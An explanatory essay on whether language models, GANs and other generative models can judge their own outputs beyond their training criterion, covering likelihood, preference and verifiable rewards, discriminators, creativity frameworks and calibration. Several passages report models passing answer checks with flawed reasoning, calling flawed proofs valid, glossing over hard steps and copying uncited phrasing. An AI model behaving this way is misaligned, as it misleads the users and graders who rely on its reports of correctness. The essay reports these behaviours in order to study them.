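# Can a generative model judge the quality of its own outputs beyond the criterion it was trained on?

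## What is a generative model trained to do, and what would count as judging beyond it?

A generative model learns from examples to produce new text, images or other data. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise or lower some quantity, called the training criterion. For a language model, this may be the probability it assigns to human-written text, or a score that people or a checking program give its answers.

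None of these quantities is quite what users want. Someone who asks for a mathematical proof wants it to be correct, preferably worth reading, and sometimes one that nobody has found before. So it is an open question whether a model can tell which of its outputs are correct, good or new, or whether its judgments only reflect the criterion it was trained on. The answer depends a good deal on what "judge" and "beyond" mean. Proofs are a useful test case because they can be likely, persuasive, correct or new in almost any combination.

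### How a language model writes a proof

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) use a short string to explain byte-pair encoding, the usual way of making tokens. In abcababc, the most common neighbouring pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. Running the same procedure on a large body of internet text gives a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are a single token.

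Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the request is for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and the output so far reads "Let the numbers be 2a + 1 and 2b +". Nearly all the probability should now sit on "1". The opening word was a more open choice, since a proof can start with "Let" or "Suppose" or several other things. To sample an output, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and carries on until it draws a special token that marks the end. (A setting called temperature makes the draw favour likely tokens more or less strongly.)

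The probability of the whole output, its likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and everything before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a proof gets longer. A proof of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a likelihood of about two in a hundred trillion, so a long careful proof can easily be less likely than a short sloppy one. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, doesn't reliably find the most likely proof. For example, if "Let" has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.3, while "Suppose" has probability 0.4 and its best continuation has probability 0.9, greedy decoding starts with "Let" and produces a proof of likelihood at most 0.18, though one of likelihood 0.36 was available. Searching every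 possible sequence would find the most likely proof, but Baptista and colleagues point out that the computation required grows exponentially with length.

No step in this procedure tests whether the proof is valid. If the user then asks the model whether it is, the model samples the tokens of its reply by the same procedure.

### Three training criteria

**Maximum likelihood** is where nearly all language models start. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make a large collection of existing text as probable as possible, token by token:

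$$\max_\theta \sum_{n}\sum_{k} \log p_\theta\big(x^{(n)}_k \mid x^{(n)}_1,\dots,x^{(n)}_{k-1}\big)$$

Here $n$ indexes the documents and $k$ the tokens in each. Baptista and colleagues show that a flexible enough model, at the optimum, would reproduce the probabilities of the text it learned from, including those of bad proofs. For example, the "proof" that 1 = 2, which hides a division by zero, appears on many web pages, and training raises its probability along with that of everything else on them. Those pages usually explain the trick as well, and training also raises the probability of the explanation, so a model may still learn something about correctness this way. Some human judgement also enters training, since developers filter the text and adjust the mixture of sources to improve results on particular tests.

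A model with only this training is a base model, and it continues text rather than answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" Similarly, if a base model is prompted with a request for a proof, the next exercise on a problem sheet is a reasonable output.

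**Reward from human preferences** usually comes later. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A separate reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. In the standard version, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so a gap of 1 means about 73%. Training then raises the average score of the model's own answers, less a penalty for drifting away from the model it started with:

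$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its starting point. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the one it was compared with. A labeller shown two invalid proofs still has to pick one, and may well pick the one that reads better.

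**Reward from checkable answers** keeps that formula and swaps the reward model for a checking function $v$. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,v(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a version without the penalty term, in which $v$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and every token in the answer gets the same reward. Training therefore raises the share of answers that pass the check. The check may be a set of tests for code or, for mathematics, a formal proof checker such as Lean, which verifies each step of a proof. An answer can still pass the check without being right, a weakness that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does not resolve. In mathematics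 this matters most when the check covers only the final number, because a model can reach the right number through flawed logic or lucky errors, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) observes.

Maximum likelihood, then, involves no scoring of the model's own outputs at all, while both kinds of reward score nothing else.

Most image generators are instead diffusion models. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes how a diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns pictures into noise, so that it can start from noise and produce a picture. Developers can then train it on human preferences, much as they train a language model.

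Terence Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that generative AI optimises for outputs that look satisfactory, not for the property that this appearance is supposed to indicate. That seems right for models trained on likelihood or human preferences. It is less obviously right for models trained on a reward from Lean. Passing Lean's check is very nearly the same as being a valid proof of the formal statement, although validity is only one of the things people want from a proof.

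### Correct, good and new

A proof is correct if every step follows, but it can be correct without being good or new. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial in June 2026 that gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions the contributing mathematicians had never published. Expert referees graded the 39 resulting solutions, with most weight on correctness, and separately assessed the novelty of the ideas and the quality of the writing. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

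In the results, some proofs had one of these properties but lacked another. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry, all by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar question, so their proofs were correct but not very new. Several of the write-ups borrowed the author's phrasing, terminology and even labels without citing the paper. On a problem about stochastic differential equations, one system found a correct proof that took a different route from the human solution and impressed the referees. A common fault was a write-up that looked like a proof but might not be one, because it treated the routine steps in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest one with a phrase like "standard arguments".

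Wrong proofs from language models usually still look like proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), the model stated that it could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. This appearance can also mislead automatic graders. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a language-model grader that gave too much credit to sophisticated but flawed arguments. One of these presented an elaborate construction but omitted a necessary check that certain paths do not cross.

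Quality is harder to define than correctness because people disagree about what it consists of. Tao's older essay *What is good mathematics?* lists more than a dozen things the phrase could mean, including technique, insight, exposition, taste and beauty, and finds no general agreement on how to weigh them. Even clear writing can mislead. In the 2026 essay, Tao argues that a proof can be too slick, so that the hard steps read as easily as the routine ones and the reader no longer knows where to slow down. A labeller who rewards smooth prose could be rewarding this flaw. A model's verdict on quality can therefore agree with one group of mathematicians and not with another, and there is no checker like Lean to settle the disagreement.

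Nobody can tell whether a proof is new by reading it alone, because novelty depends on what people have already written. AI systems have proved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of them, Problem 397, turned out to be a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). For Problem 728, Lean accepted the AI's proof, and a forum participant with a strong record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) still notes that nobody can rule out an earlier proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that a screening of 700 Erdős conjectures labeled "open" found answers to 13, five through seemingly new AI solutions and eight in the existing literature.

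### What "beyond the criterion" could mean

On the weakest reading, a model judges beyond its criterion if it can assess a property that has no term in the criterion. The likelihood formula has no term for validity, so a base model would qualify if its verdicts on proofs tracked validity. Ordinary training could produce this ability, because training text includes marked homework, referee reports and corrections, and it is easier to predict what follows "The error is in line" with some ability to locate the error.

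Shao and colleagues report that models rewarded for correct final answers often called flawed proofs valid, even when the flaws were obvious. They responded by adding validity to the training criterion. Experts scored proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier model received more reward the closer its scores were to theirs. The model that wrote the proofs then learned to grade its own work, with a weight of 0.76 on the proof and 0.24 on the self-assessment. If the written self-analysis is otherwise faultless, a proof that deserves 0 receives a reward of 0.24 when the model grades it 0 and nothing when the model grades it 1, while a correct proof graded 1 receives 1. This is a sensible way to reward honest self-assessment, but because validity is now part of the criterion, the model's verdicts on validity no longer go beyond it in this sense, however good they are. The same verdicts would go beyond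 the criterion if the model had been rewarded only for correct final answers.

On a more demanding reading, the model's verdicts must be more accurate than its training signal. This is quite ordinary when the signal's errors are random. Suppose labellers mark proofs as valid or invalid and err at random one time in five. A model that fits their labels well will learn that a certain kind of flawed proof is labelled "invalid" four times out of five, and if it gives the majority label as its verdict, it will be right every time. But if the errors are systematic, such as the preference for long answers that Lambert lists among the known biases in preference data, a model that fits the data well will reproduce them. Showing that a model has outdone its signal also requires a more accurate test than the signal, such as checking a model trained on labellers' opinions against Lean. Shao and colleagues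 found that the labels from their automatic process aligned well with expert judgement, which is evidence that the process matched the experts but not that it surpassed them.

The most ambitious reading is that a model could reject the criterion itself. Tao gives a human example, repeatedly changing a goal for mathematics after imagining work that would meet it and still be inadequate. The first goal is to solve as many open problems as possible. This invites wrong proofs, so Tao adds verification. But a verified proof may be one that nobody understands, so the third version requires clear communication. The fourth requires other mathematicians to digest and accept the result, and the fifth requires the result to enter the definitive theory of the field.

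For a model trained to pass a proof checker, the counterpart would be to treat passing as the wrong target and judge proofs by some other standard from then on. A paragraph in which the model says it has done this would be poor evidence. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the measure of success in mathematics is human understanding and not a quota of theorems, and a model can repeat this simply because it is likely text. It would be stronger evidence if a model, without being told to, gave up reward to produce the proof it had rated better. Further training on the same reward would then tend to make that choice less likely.

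## Does a fixed training criterion limit what a model can judge?

A sceptic can argue that a model never judges beyond its training criterion, in any sense of "beyond". The argument is short:

1. Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise or lower one fixed function.
2. Every verdict the model gives comes from those parameters, so it is a product of that training.
3. So no verdict can go beyond the function.

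The first premise is close enough to true. Developers usually train a language model on several criteria in turn, but they choose all of them, and a sceptic can treat the sequence as one function. The second premise is incomplete, because a verdict on a proof also depends on the proof, which may not have existed when training ended. However, how the model responds to that proof still comes from training.

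A process that selects for one thing can produce abilities concerned with other things. Biological evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who can tell a valid proof from an invalid one. A fixed training criterion therefore doesn't by itself imply that a model can judge its outputs only by that criterion. But evolution also produced many species that can't evaluate proofs, so the example leaves open whether any particular model can judge its outputs by other standards.

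### Deutsch's case against fixed objectives

The physicist David Deutsch makes a related argument in "Creative Blocks", an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create knowledge by conjecture and criticism, guessing at an explanation and then looking for what is wrong with it. On this view, a program that could never violate predetermined constraints would lack creativity.

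*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) argues that the space of possible ideas is far too large to search exhaustively, that nothing settles in advance what the search is for, and that there is no criterion of truth to apply to each idea in turn. Objectives are also ideas, which people invent during the search and keep modifying. Tao's successive goals for mathematics are a good example, since each fixed a problem with the one before.

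Deutsch contrasts this with chess engines, whose goal has not changed since Alan Turing designed the first one in 1948. He argues that every improvement since then has come from narrowing the search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A general intelligence could decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation, or invent a different game. Deutsch concludes that building a general intelligence will require abandoning the practice of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

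"Creative Blocks" also argues that programmers who want a program to produce new explanations of dark matter can't specify it by listing the explanations they would accept. None of those would be new, because the programmers would already have thought of them. Readers quote and dispute this argument in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

One commenter replies that nobody needs the list, since a program could generate hypotheses and check them against existing data. This seems right as far as it goes. A fixed criterion can be met by something new, because people can often write a test without knowing what will pass it. For example, someone who doesn't know which two whole numbers greater than 1 have a product of 8,051 can still check the answer, 83 and 97, by multiplying. Similarly, the proof checker Lean can accept a proof that nobody has thought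 of before.

Another commenter defends Deutsch by pointing out that no one can test every possible hypothesis, so a workable search needs some sense along the way of which ones are promising. Agreement with data is also a weak test of an explanation, since a theory that only lists every observation made so far agrees with the data without explaining any of it. Deutsch's argument therefore looks stronger for explanations than for proofs, which can be checked by a test that bad candidates almost never pass. AI systems have since found new proofs for research problems without needing to revise the standard for what counts as a proof.

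Deutsch's more recent position emphasizes choosing what to think about. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he was responding to a test that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed, in which a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and explains why it picked that problem and how it reached the solution. Deutsch said that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. But if OpenAI trained GPT-8 as it trained the earlier models, training on testable objectives would have produced general intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers must drop such objectives.

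### Judges in the training text

Language models also train on marked homework and referee reports, which are a more ordinary source of standards. A small calculation shows how strongly training rewards a model for learning from them.

Suppose a training set contains many proofs, each followed by a referee's verdict of "valid" or "invalid". Half the proofs are valid, and the referees are always right. Under maximum likelihood, the loss on each verdict is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that ignores the proofs can achieve an average loss of 1 bit at best, by giving each verdict a probability of 1/2. A model that can work out the right verdict nine times in ten, and gives its guess a probability of 0.9, has an average loss of about 0.47 bits, so training favours it.

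Training also favours shortcuts. If neat formatting alone predicts the verdict eight times in ten, a model that looks only at formatting has a loss of about 0.72 bits on the verdict, which already achieves just over half of the reduction in loss. The verdict is also only one word among hundreds on the page, so a model can do well on the criterion overall and still judge poorly. The criterion allows a model to learn about validity and somewhat favours this, but doesn't guarantee it.

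If a model does learn to give good verdicts this way, it isn't obvious whether to call them judgement or an imitation of judges. The case for imitation is that a base model's verdict is a prediction of what somebody would write. The same model is likely to list errors if the preceding text suggests a strict journal, and to give praise if it suggests a forum where amateurs congratulate each other. A person whose verdict on a proof depended on whose role they were playing would be imitating judges.

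On the other hand, a model has no recorded verdict to copy when a proof is new. To predict what a careful referee would write about the proof, the model has to respond in some way to any flaws in it. People also learn their standards from teachers and referees, and we don't usually conclude from this that they can't judge.

In his 2019 essay, Deutsch argues that AI lacks the ability in question, but he draws a useful distinction between two kinds of imitation. Early humans learned from their elders to make clothes and campfires. Deutsch holds that nobody can imitate new and complex behaviour like this without understanding what its parts are for. He contrasts it with "aping", which relies on inborn mechanisms and works only for much simpler behaviour. By that standard, a model that reliably located errors in unfamiliar proofs would be doing more than aping the referees. Deutsch wrote that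 no AI of the time could imitate with understanding, which was probably true of refereeing in 2019.

The same essay also undermines the sceptic's missing premise. Deutsch argues that human creativity evolved because it helped people copy their culture faithfully, and that for hundreds of thousands of years almost nobody used it to innovate. If so, selection for copying produced an ability to improve on what people copied. But Deutsch adds that early societies suppressed this ability by punishing deviation and rewarding conformity, so thoroughly that in a typical generation nobody invented anything. The analogy with reward training is loose, but it suggests that a model could have a capacity for judgement that its rewards discourage it from using.

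The two answers also lead to different predictions. If a model mostly imitates the superficial features of refereeing, its verdicts should get worse when a sound proof is badly formatted or when the prompt implies a careless judge. If it responds to the flaws in a proof, its verdicts should stay fairly accurate under those changes. A single model could easily do both, depending on the kind of proof.

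### A network with a built-in judge

A generative adversarial network (GAN) makes it easier to see what a criterion contributes, because it trains a judge alongside the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the design. One network, the generator $G$, turns random numbers $z$ into an output such as a picture. The other, the discriminator $D$, takes a picture and estimates the probability that it came from the training data rather than the generator. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

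Both networks train on a single quantity, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator scores real pictures high, and the second is high when it scores generated pictures low. Training alternates between the two networks, and in the 2014 experiments each took one step at a time.

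To find the best possible discriminator, hold the generator fixed. Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ be the probability densities of picture $x$ in the data and in the generator's output. Then

$$V = \int \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

If $D$ can take any value at each picture, whatever its values elsewhere, the best discriminator maximises the bracket separately for every $x$. The bracket has the form $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$. Its slope, $a/y - b/(1-y)$, falls as $y$ rises and reaches zero at $y = a/(a+b)$, which is therefore the maximum. So

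$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) sets this derivation as an exercise and makes explicit the assumption that each value of $D$ can be chosen freely, which no real network fully satisfies.

The formula compares frequencies and has no term for quality. Suppose lighthouses make up 3% of the data and 1% of the generator's pictures, and the generated lighthouses look exactly like the real ones. The best discriminator gives a lighthouse a score of 3/(3+1), or 0.75. If the generator then produces lighthouses 9% of the time, the score drops to 3/(3+9), or 0.25, although the lighthouses are no worse than before.

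When the generator matches the data exactly, $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, and the best discriminator gives 1/2 to every picture. The quantity $V$ is then $\log\frac12 + \log\frac12 = -\log 4$, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the lowest value the generator can reach against the best discriminator:

$$\max_D V(D,G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$$

Here JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. So the only optimum is a perfect copy of the data distribution, and there the discriminator, the model's built-in judge, gives the best and worst pictures in the collection the same score.

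The sceptic is right about the discriminator. Its judgments can't go beyond the criterion, because it is trained only to tell data from generated output, and the training pictures include no judgments of other pictures. A base language model has an equally fixed criterion, and its optimum is also a copy of the data distribution, but its data include referee reports, in which people judge other texts. What a model can judge seems to depend at least as much on its data as on whether its criterion is fixed.

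In practice, a discriminator doesn't have to end up at 1/2. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) shows how to build one that separates any given finite set of real pictures from a given set of generated ones. Its single hidden layer stores a copy of every picture in both sets. The network matches each incoming picture to its stored copy and returns a score a little above 1/2 if the copy is real and a little below if it is generated. Separating 1,000 real pictures of 28 by 28 pixels from 1,000 generated ones takes about 1.57 million parameters, which is small by current standards. But the network has only memorised which picture came from where, and it would do this equally well if the generator were perfect. Goodfellow and colleagues cite the risk of such overfitting as one reason not to train the discriminator to completion at each step.

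### Using the discriminator, and changing its target

As long as the generator is imperfect, the discriminator's scores do contain information, and a program can use them to filter the generator's output. Rearranging the formula for $D^*$ gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)} = \frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}$$

*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi et al., 2018) uses the trained discriminator to decide which of the generator's pictures to keep. Each picture $x$ is kept with probability $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(M\,p_g(x))$, where $M$ is a constant large enough that this never exceeds 1. The density of the kept pictures is proportional to $p_g \times p_{\text{data}}/(M p_g) = p_{\text{data}}/M$, so with a perfect discriminator they follow the data distribution exactly.

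Suppose the data are half cats and half dogs, but the generator makes 80% cats. The ratio of the data density to the generator's density is 0.625 for cats and 2.5 for dogs. With $M = 2.5$, the program keeps every dog and a quarter of the cats, so 100 generated pictures yield 20 of each.

The built-in judge has improved on the generator's own output here, but only by bringing it closer to the criterion's original target. The filter also can't supply a kind of picture that the generator never makes, and it may have to discard most of the pictures the generator does make. If one rare kind of picture is a thousand times more common in the data than in the generator's output, $M$ has to be at least 1,000, and the program throws away at least 999 pictures in every 1,000. For this sort of reason, *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) criticises the amount of computation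 the method requires.

That work also gives the general formula for filtering. If a judge accepts picture $x$ with probability $a(x)$, the accepted pictures have density $p_g(x)\,a(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the overall share accepted. A discriminator that scores every picture 1/2 makes $a(x)$ constant, so the filter discards pictures at random and leaves the distribution unchanged.

A developer who wants something other than a copy of the data can change the training criterion. Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) argue in *CAN* that the design of ordinary GANs limits their ability to produce creative work. Their Creative Adversarial Network learns artistic styles from existing art, and its modified objective rewards the generator for departing as far as possible from those styles while staying as close as possible to the distribution of art in general. These aims conflict because a picture that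 resembles no known style may not resemble art either.

In experiments, people could not distinguish the network's pictures from work by contemporary artists shown at top art fairs. This is good evidence that the pictures pass as art, but much weaker evidence that the network can judge art. Elgammal and colleagues decided that departing from known styles was desirable, so in Deutsch's terms, people revised the objective and the program continued to meet it. The new criterion is as fixed as the old one, and the network cannot detect that a particular departure was a bad idea unless the picture also stops looking like art.

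### Separating the space, the search and the evaluation

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, gives a more exact account of what a fixed criterion rules out. The framework is a formal version of the philosopher Margaret Boden's theory of creativity, and it describes a creative system with three sets of rules:

- $\mathcal{R}$ defines the space, that is, what counts as a thing of the relevant kind.
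- $\mathcal{T}$ describes how a particular creator searches for such things.
- $\mathcal{E}$ evaluates what the search finds.

For a mathematician, $\mathcal{R}$ might be the rules of logic, $\mathcal{T}$ the techniques they tend to try, and $\mathcal{E}$ the standard a journal uses to decide whether a proof is worth printing. Wiggins's own example is harmonising a melody in the style of Bach. An expert organist and a struggling student work under the same $\mathcal{R}$, but the organist has a much better $\mathcal{T}$.

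Keeping the sets apart lets us identify how a system has failed. Wiggins calls the failure conceptual uninspiration if the space contains nothing of value, and one remedy is to change $\mathcal{R}$. If the space contains valuable things but the search never reaches them, the failure is generative uninspiration, and the usual remedy is a new search technique. The search may also produce something that $\mathcal{R}$ doesn't allow, which Wiggins calls an aberration. If the result is valuable under $\mathcal{E}$, the sensible response is to widen the space to include it. Otherwise, it is to adjust the search to stop producing such results.

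A fixed criterion can therefore reward even a radical change of concepts, though Deutsch's chess example tends to obscure this. The chemist August Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when the accepted theory allowed only chains. His proposal changed the rules, $\mathcal{R}$, but Wiggins points out that the test of the theory, whether it explained the chemical data, stayed the same. The new rules replaced the old ones because they did better on that test. In the formal version, a system can search through possible rule sets as well as individual ideas, and a change of rules counts as valuable if it admits at least one new idea that is valuable under the old $\mathcal{E}$.

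Wiggins adds that $\mathcal{E}$ has to be independent of $\mathcal{R}$, since otherwise a system with a finite space will stagnate. The ordinary GAN doesn't meet this condition, because the data distribution determines both which pictures belong and which score well. If $p_{\text{data}}(x) = 0$, then $D^*(x) = 0$, however good the picture is. The Creative Adversarial Network makes $\mathcal{E}$ slightly more independent of $\mathcal{R}$ by rewarding departures from known styles. A reward from Lean makes it more independent still, because a proof can introduce definitions that no mathematician has used and still pass.

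The framework explains much less about how the evaluation itself could change. Wiggins notes that a new development in an art sometimes wins over only some of its practitioners, which implies that they evaluate by different rules, but he leaves how new ideas alter $\mathcal{E}$ to future work. Deutsch considers this change in evaluation the essential part of thinking. Wiggins argues that a creator must be in some sense aware of its rules to transform them rather than break them by accident. A language model can at least write out a standard for good proofs, list the standard's faults and grade the next proof by a revised one. But if its parameters stay the same, the revised standard lasts only as long as the text stating it stays in the model's context.

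## Does a model's confidence in an output show how good it is?

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce, so a program can compute the likelihood of two proofs and keep the likelier one. This gives something like a verdict without the model having to write out a standard, but likely outputs often aren't good ones. A program can also measure confidence by counting how often the model's samples agree, and a user can ask the model how sure it is. These measures tend to be more informative than likelihood, though how far to trust them depends a lot on the model's training.

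### Likelihood and quality

A model can do almost perfectly on the likelihood criterion and still produce rubbish. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give a short proof. Let $p$ be an excellent model of photographs and let $q$ produce white noise, like an untuned television. Now build a third model that uses $p$ 1% of the time and $q$ the other 99%. Its log-likelihood for any picture $x$ satisfies

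$$\ln[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)] \;\ge\; \ln[0.01\,p(x)] \;=\; \ln p(x) - \ln 100$$

The first step holds because $q(x)$ can't be negative. So the mixture loses at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats even for pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, so this loss would be hard to notice, although 99 of every 100 samples from the mixture are noise.

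Conversely, a model can produce excellent samples but give new photographs a very low likelihood. This happens when it stores its training pictures and returns them with changes too small to see.

The mixture is much better at judging pictures than at generating them. Suppose the noise is uniform. A 32 by 32 pixel colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so any particular noise picture has a log-likelihood of about −24,600 bits. A good model gives a real photograph of that size about −10,600 bits. If a program ranked 100 of the mixture's samples by likelihood, the one decent picture should come first. Theis and colleagues make a similar point about classification, where the mixture gives nearly the same answers as $p$ alone. A model's probabilities can therefore still be useful for judging even if its samples are bad.

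This ranking works because noise is hard to predict, but it fails when the wrong pictures are easy to predict. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs and trucks. The model gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, which it had never seen, than to unseen CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per pixel value and the CIFAR-10 photographs 3.46, where lower means likelier. Two other types of model behaved the same way, and a model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap partly by how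 much the pixel values vary in each collection. This suggests that pictures with less varied pixel values score well whatever the model was trained on.

Likelihood is also a poor guide to quality in diffusion models. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that a search for the images to which these models assign the highest likelihood turned up cartoons and blurry images, although the training data contained no cartoons. Images that compressed to smaller files also tended to have higher likelihood. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025), keeping the 10,000 most likely of 12,000 generated images favoured simple subjects on clean backgrounds rather than better images.

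### Why the likeliest output is an odd one

The simplest possible text is an empty one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the German translation to which a neural translation model gave the highest probability for each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token can't raise a text's probability, so their program could abandon a partial translation once it was less likely than the best complete one already found. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most likely translation was empty, containing only the end-of-text marker.

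The usual method, beam search, keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial translations at each step. When it kept ten, it missed the most likely full translation for 57.7% of sentences. It still scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while exact search, which always finds the most likely translation, scored 2.1. A larger and better model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences.

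An empty translation can be more likely than a good one, just as a short sloppy proof can be more likely than a long careful one, because a text's probability falls with each added token. An empty translation with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is about 45 times more likely than a good translation of 30 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, although sampling would almost never produce the empty one. Dividing the log-likelihood by the length of the text is a common remedy. Stahlberg and Byrne found that this corrected the lengths, but the top-scoring translations were still slightly worse than those from ordinary beam search.

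The same thing happens with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 90% of the time. In 100 flips, the most likely single sequence is all heads, with a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. Any particular sequence with 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so the chance of exactly 90 heads is about 13%, and the chance of between 85 and 95 heads is about 94%. Somebody who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect that the coin's chance of heads was higher than 90%.

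Typical outputs of a language model are like the sequences with about 10 tails. Each is very unlikely, and nearly all contain a few surprising choices. A blurred picture or an empty translation is more like the all-heads sequence, and pushing a model towards likelier outputs, for example by lowering the temperature, moves its outputs in that direction. In proofs, this would tend to favour stock phrases over the unexpected step that makes an argument work. A likelihood far above the model's usual range is more a sign of a bad output than of a good one.

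### Adding up probability over meanings

Likelihood also depends on wording, which has little to do with whether an answer is right. Asked for the capital of France, a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of the correct answer is split among them. The natural repair is to add up the probabilities of all the texts $z$ that share a meaning $k$:

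$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z\,:\,\text{meaning}(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

No program can list every phrasing, so in practice it samples several answers and groups them by meaning, usually with help from another language model. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turn the groups into a measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_k P(k \mid x)\,\log_2 P(k \mid x)$$

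Suppose a user asks where an obscure chemist was born. If nine of ten answers name Lyon in various phrasings and one names Paris, the semantic entropy is about 0.47 bits. If all ten name different cities, it is about 3.3 bits, and the model is probably making them up. But if all ten name the same wrong city, the entropy is zero. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar acknowledges that the method won't catch consistent mistakes and adds that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

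The method is useful only if agreement among samples predicts correctness, and for base models it does so surprisingly well. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had models of many sizes answer trivia and mathematics questions 50 times each. They took the most common meaning as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the confidence. When base models answered directly, with a phrase or a sentence, this confidence was nearly always well calibrated, meaning that when 70% of samples agreed, about 70% of the majority answers were right.

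The likelihood formula has no term for meaning, so this needs explaining. Suppose that on certain questions 70% of a model's samples give the same answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from the majority answer, in all its phrasings, would reduce the average loss by about 0.03 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They conjecture that training makes these adjustments whenever they are easy to learn.

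To make the adjustment, the model must predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. This is plausible for naming a capital city but not for a long calculation. Indeed, when base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became poorly calibrated. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right even when only a modest share of the samples reached it.

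This is a real but modest case of a property that training never scored directly. Very small models were as well calibrated as large ones, because a model that is usually wrong can still be calibrated if its answers vary enough.

### From generating to judging

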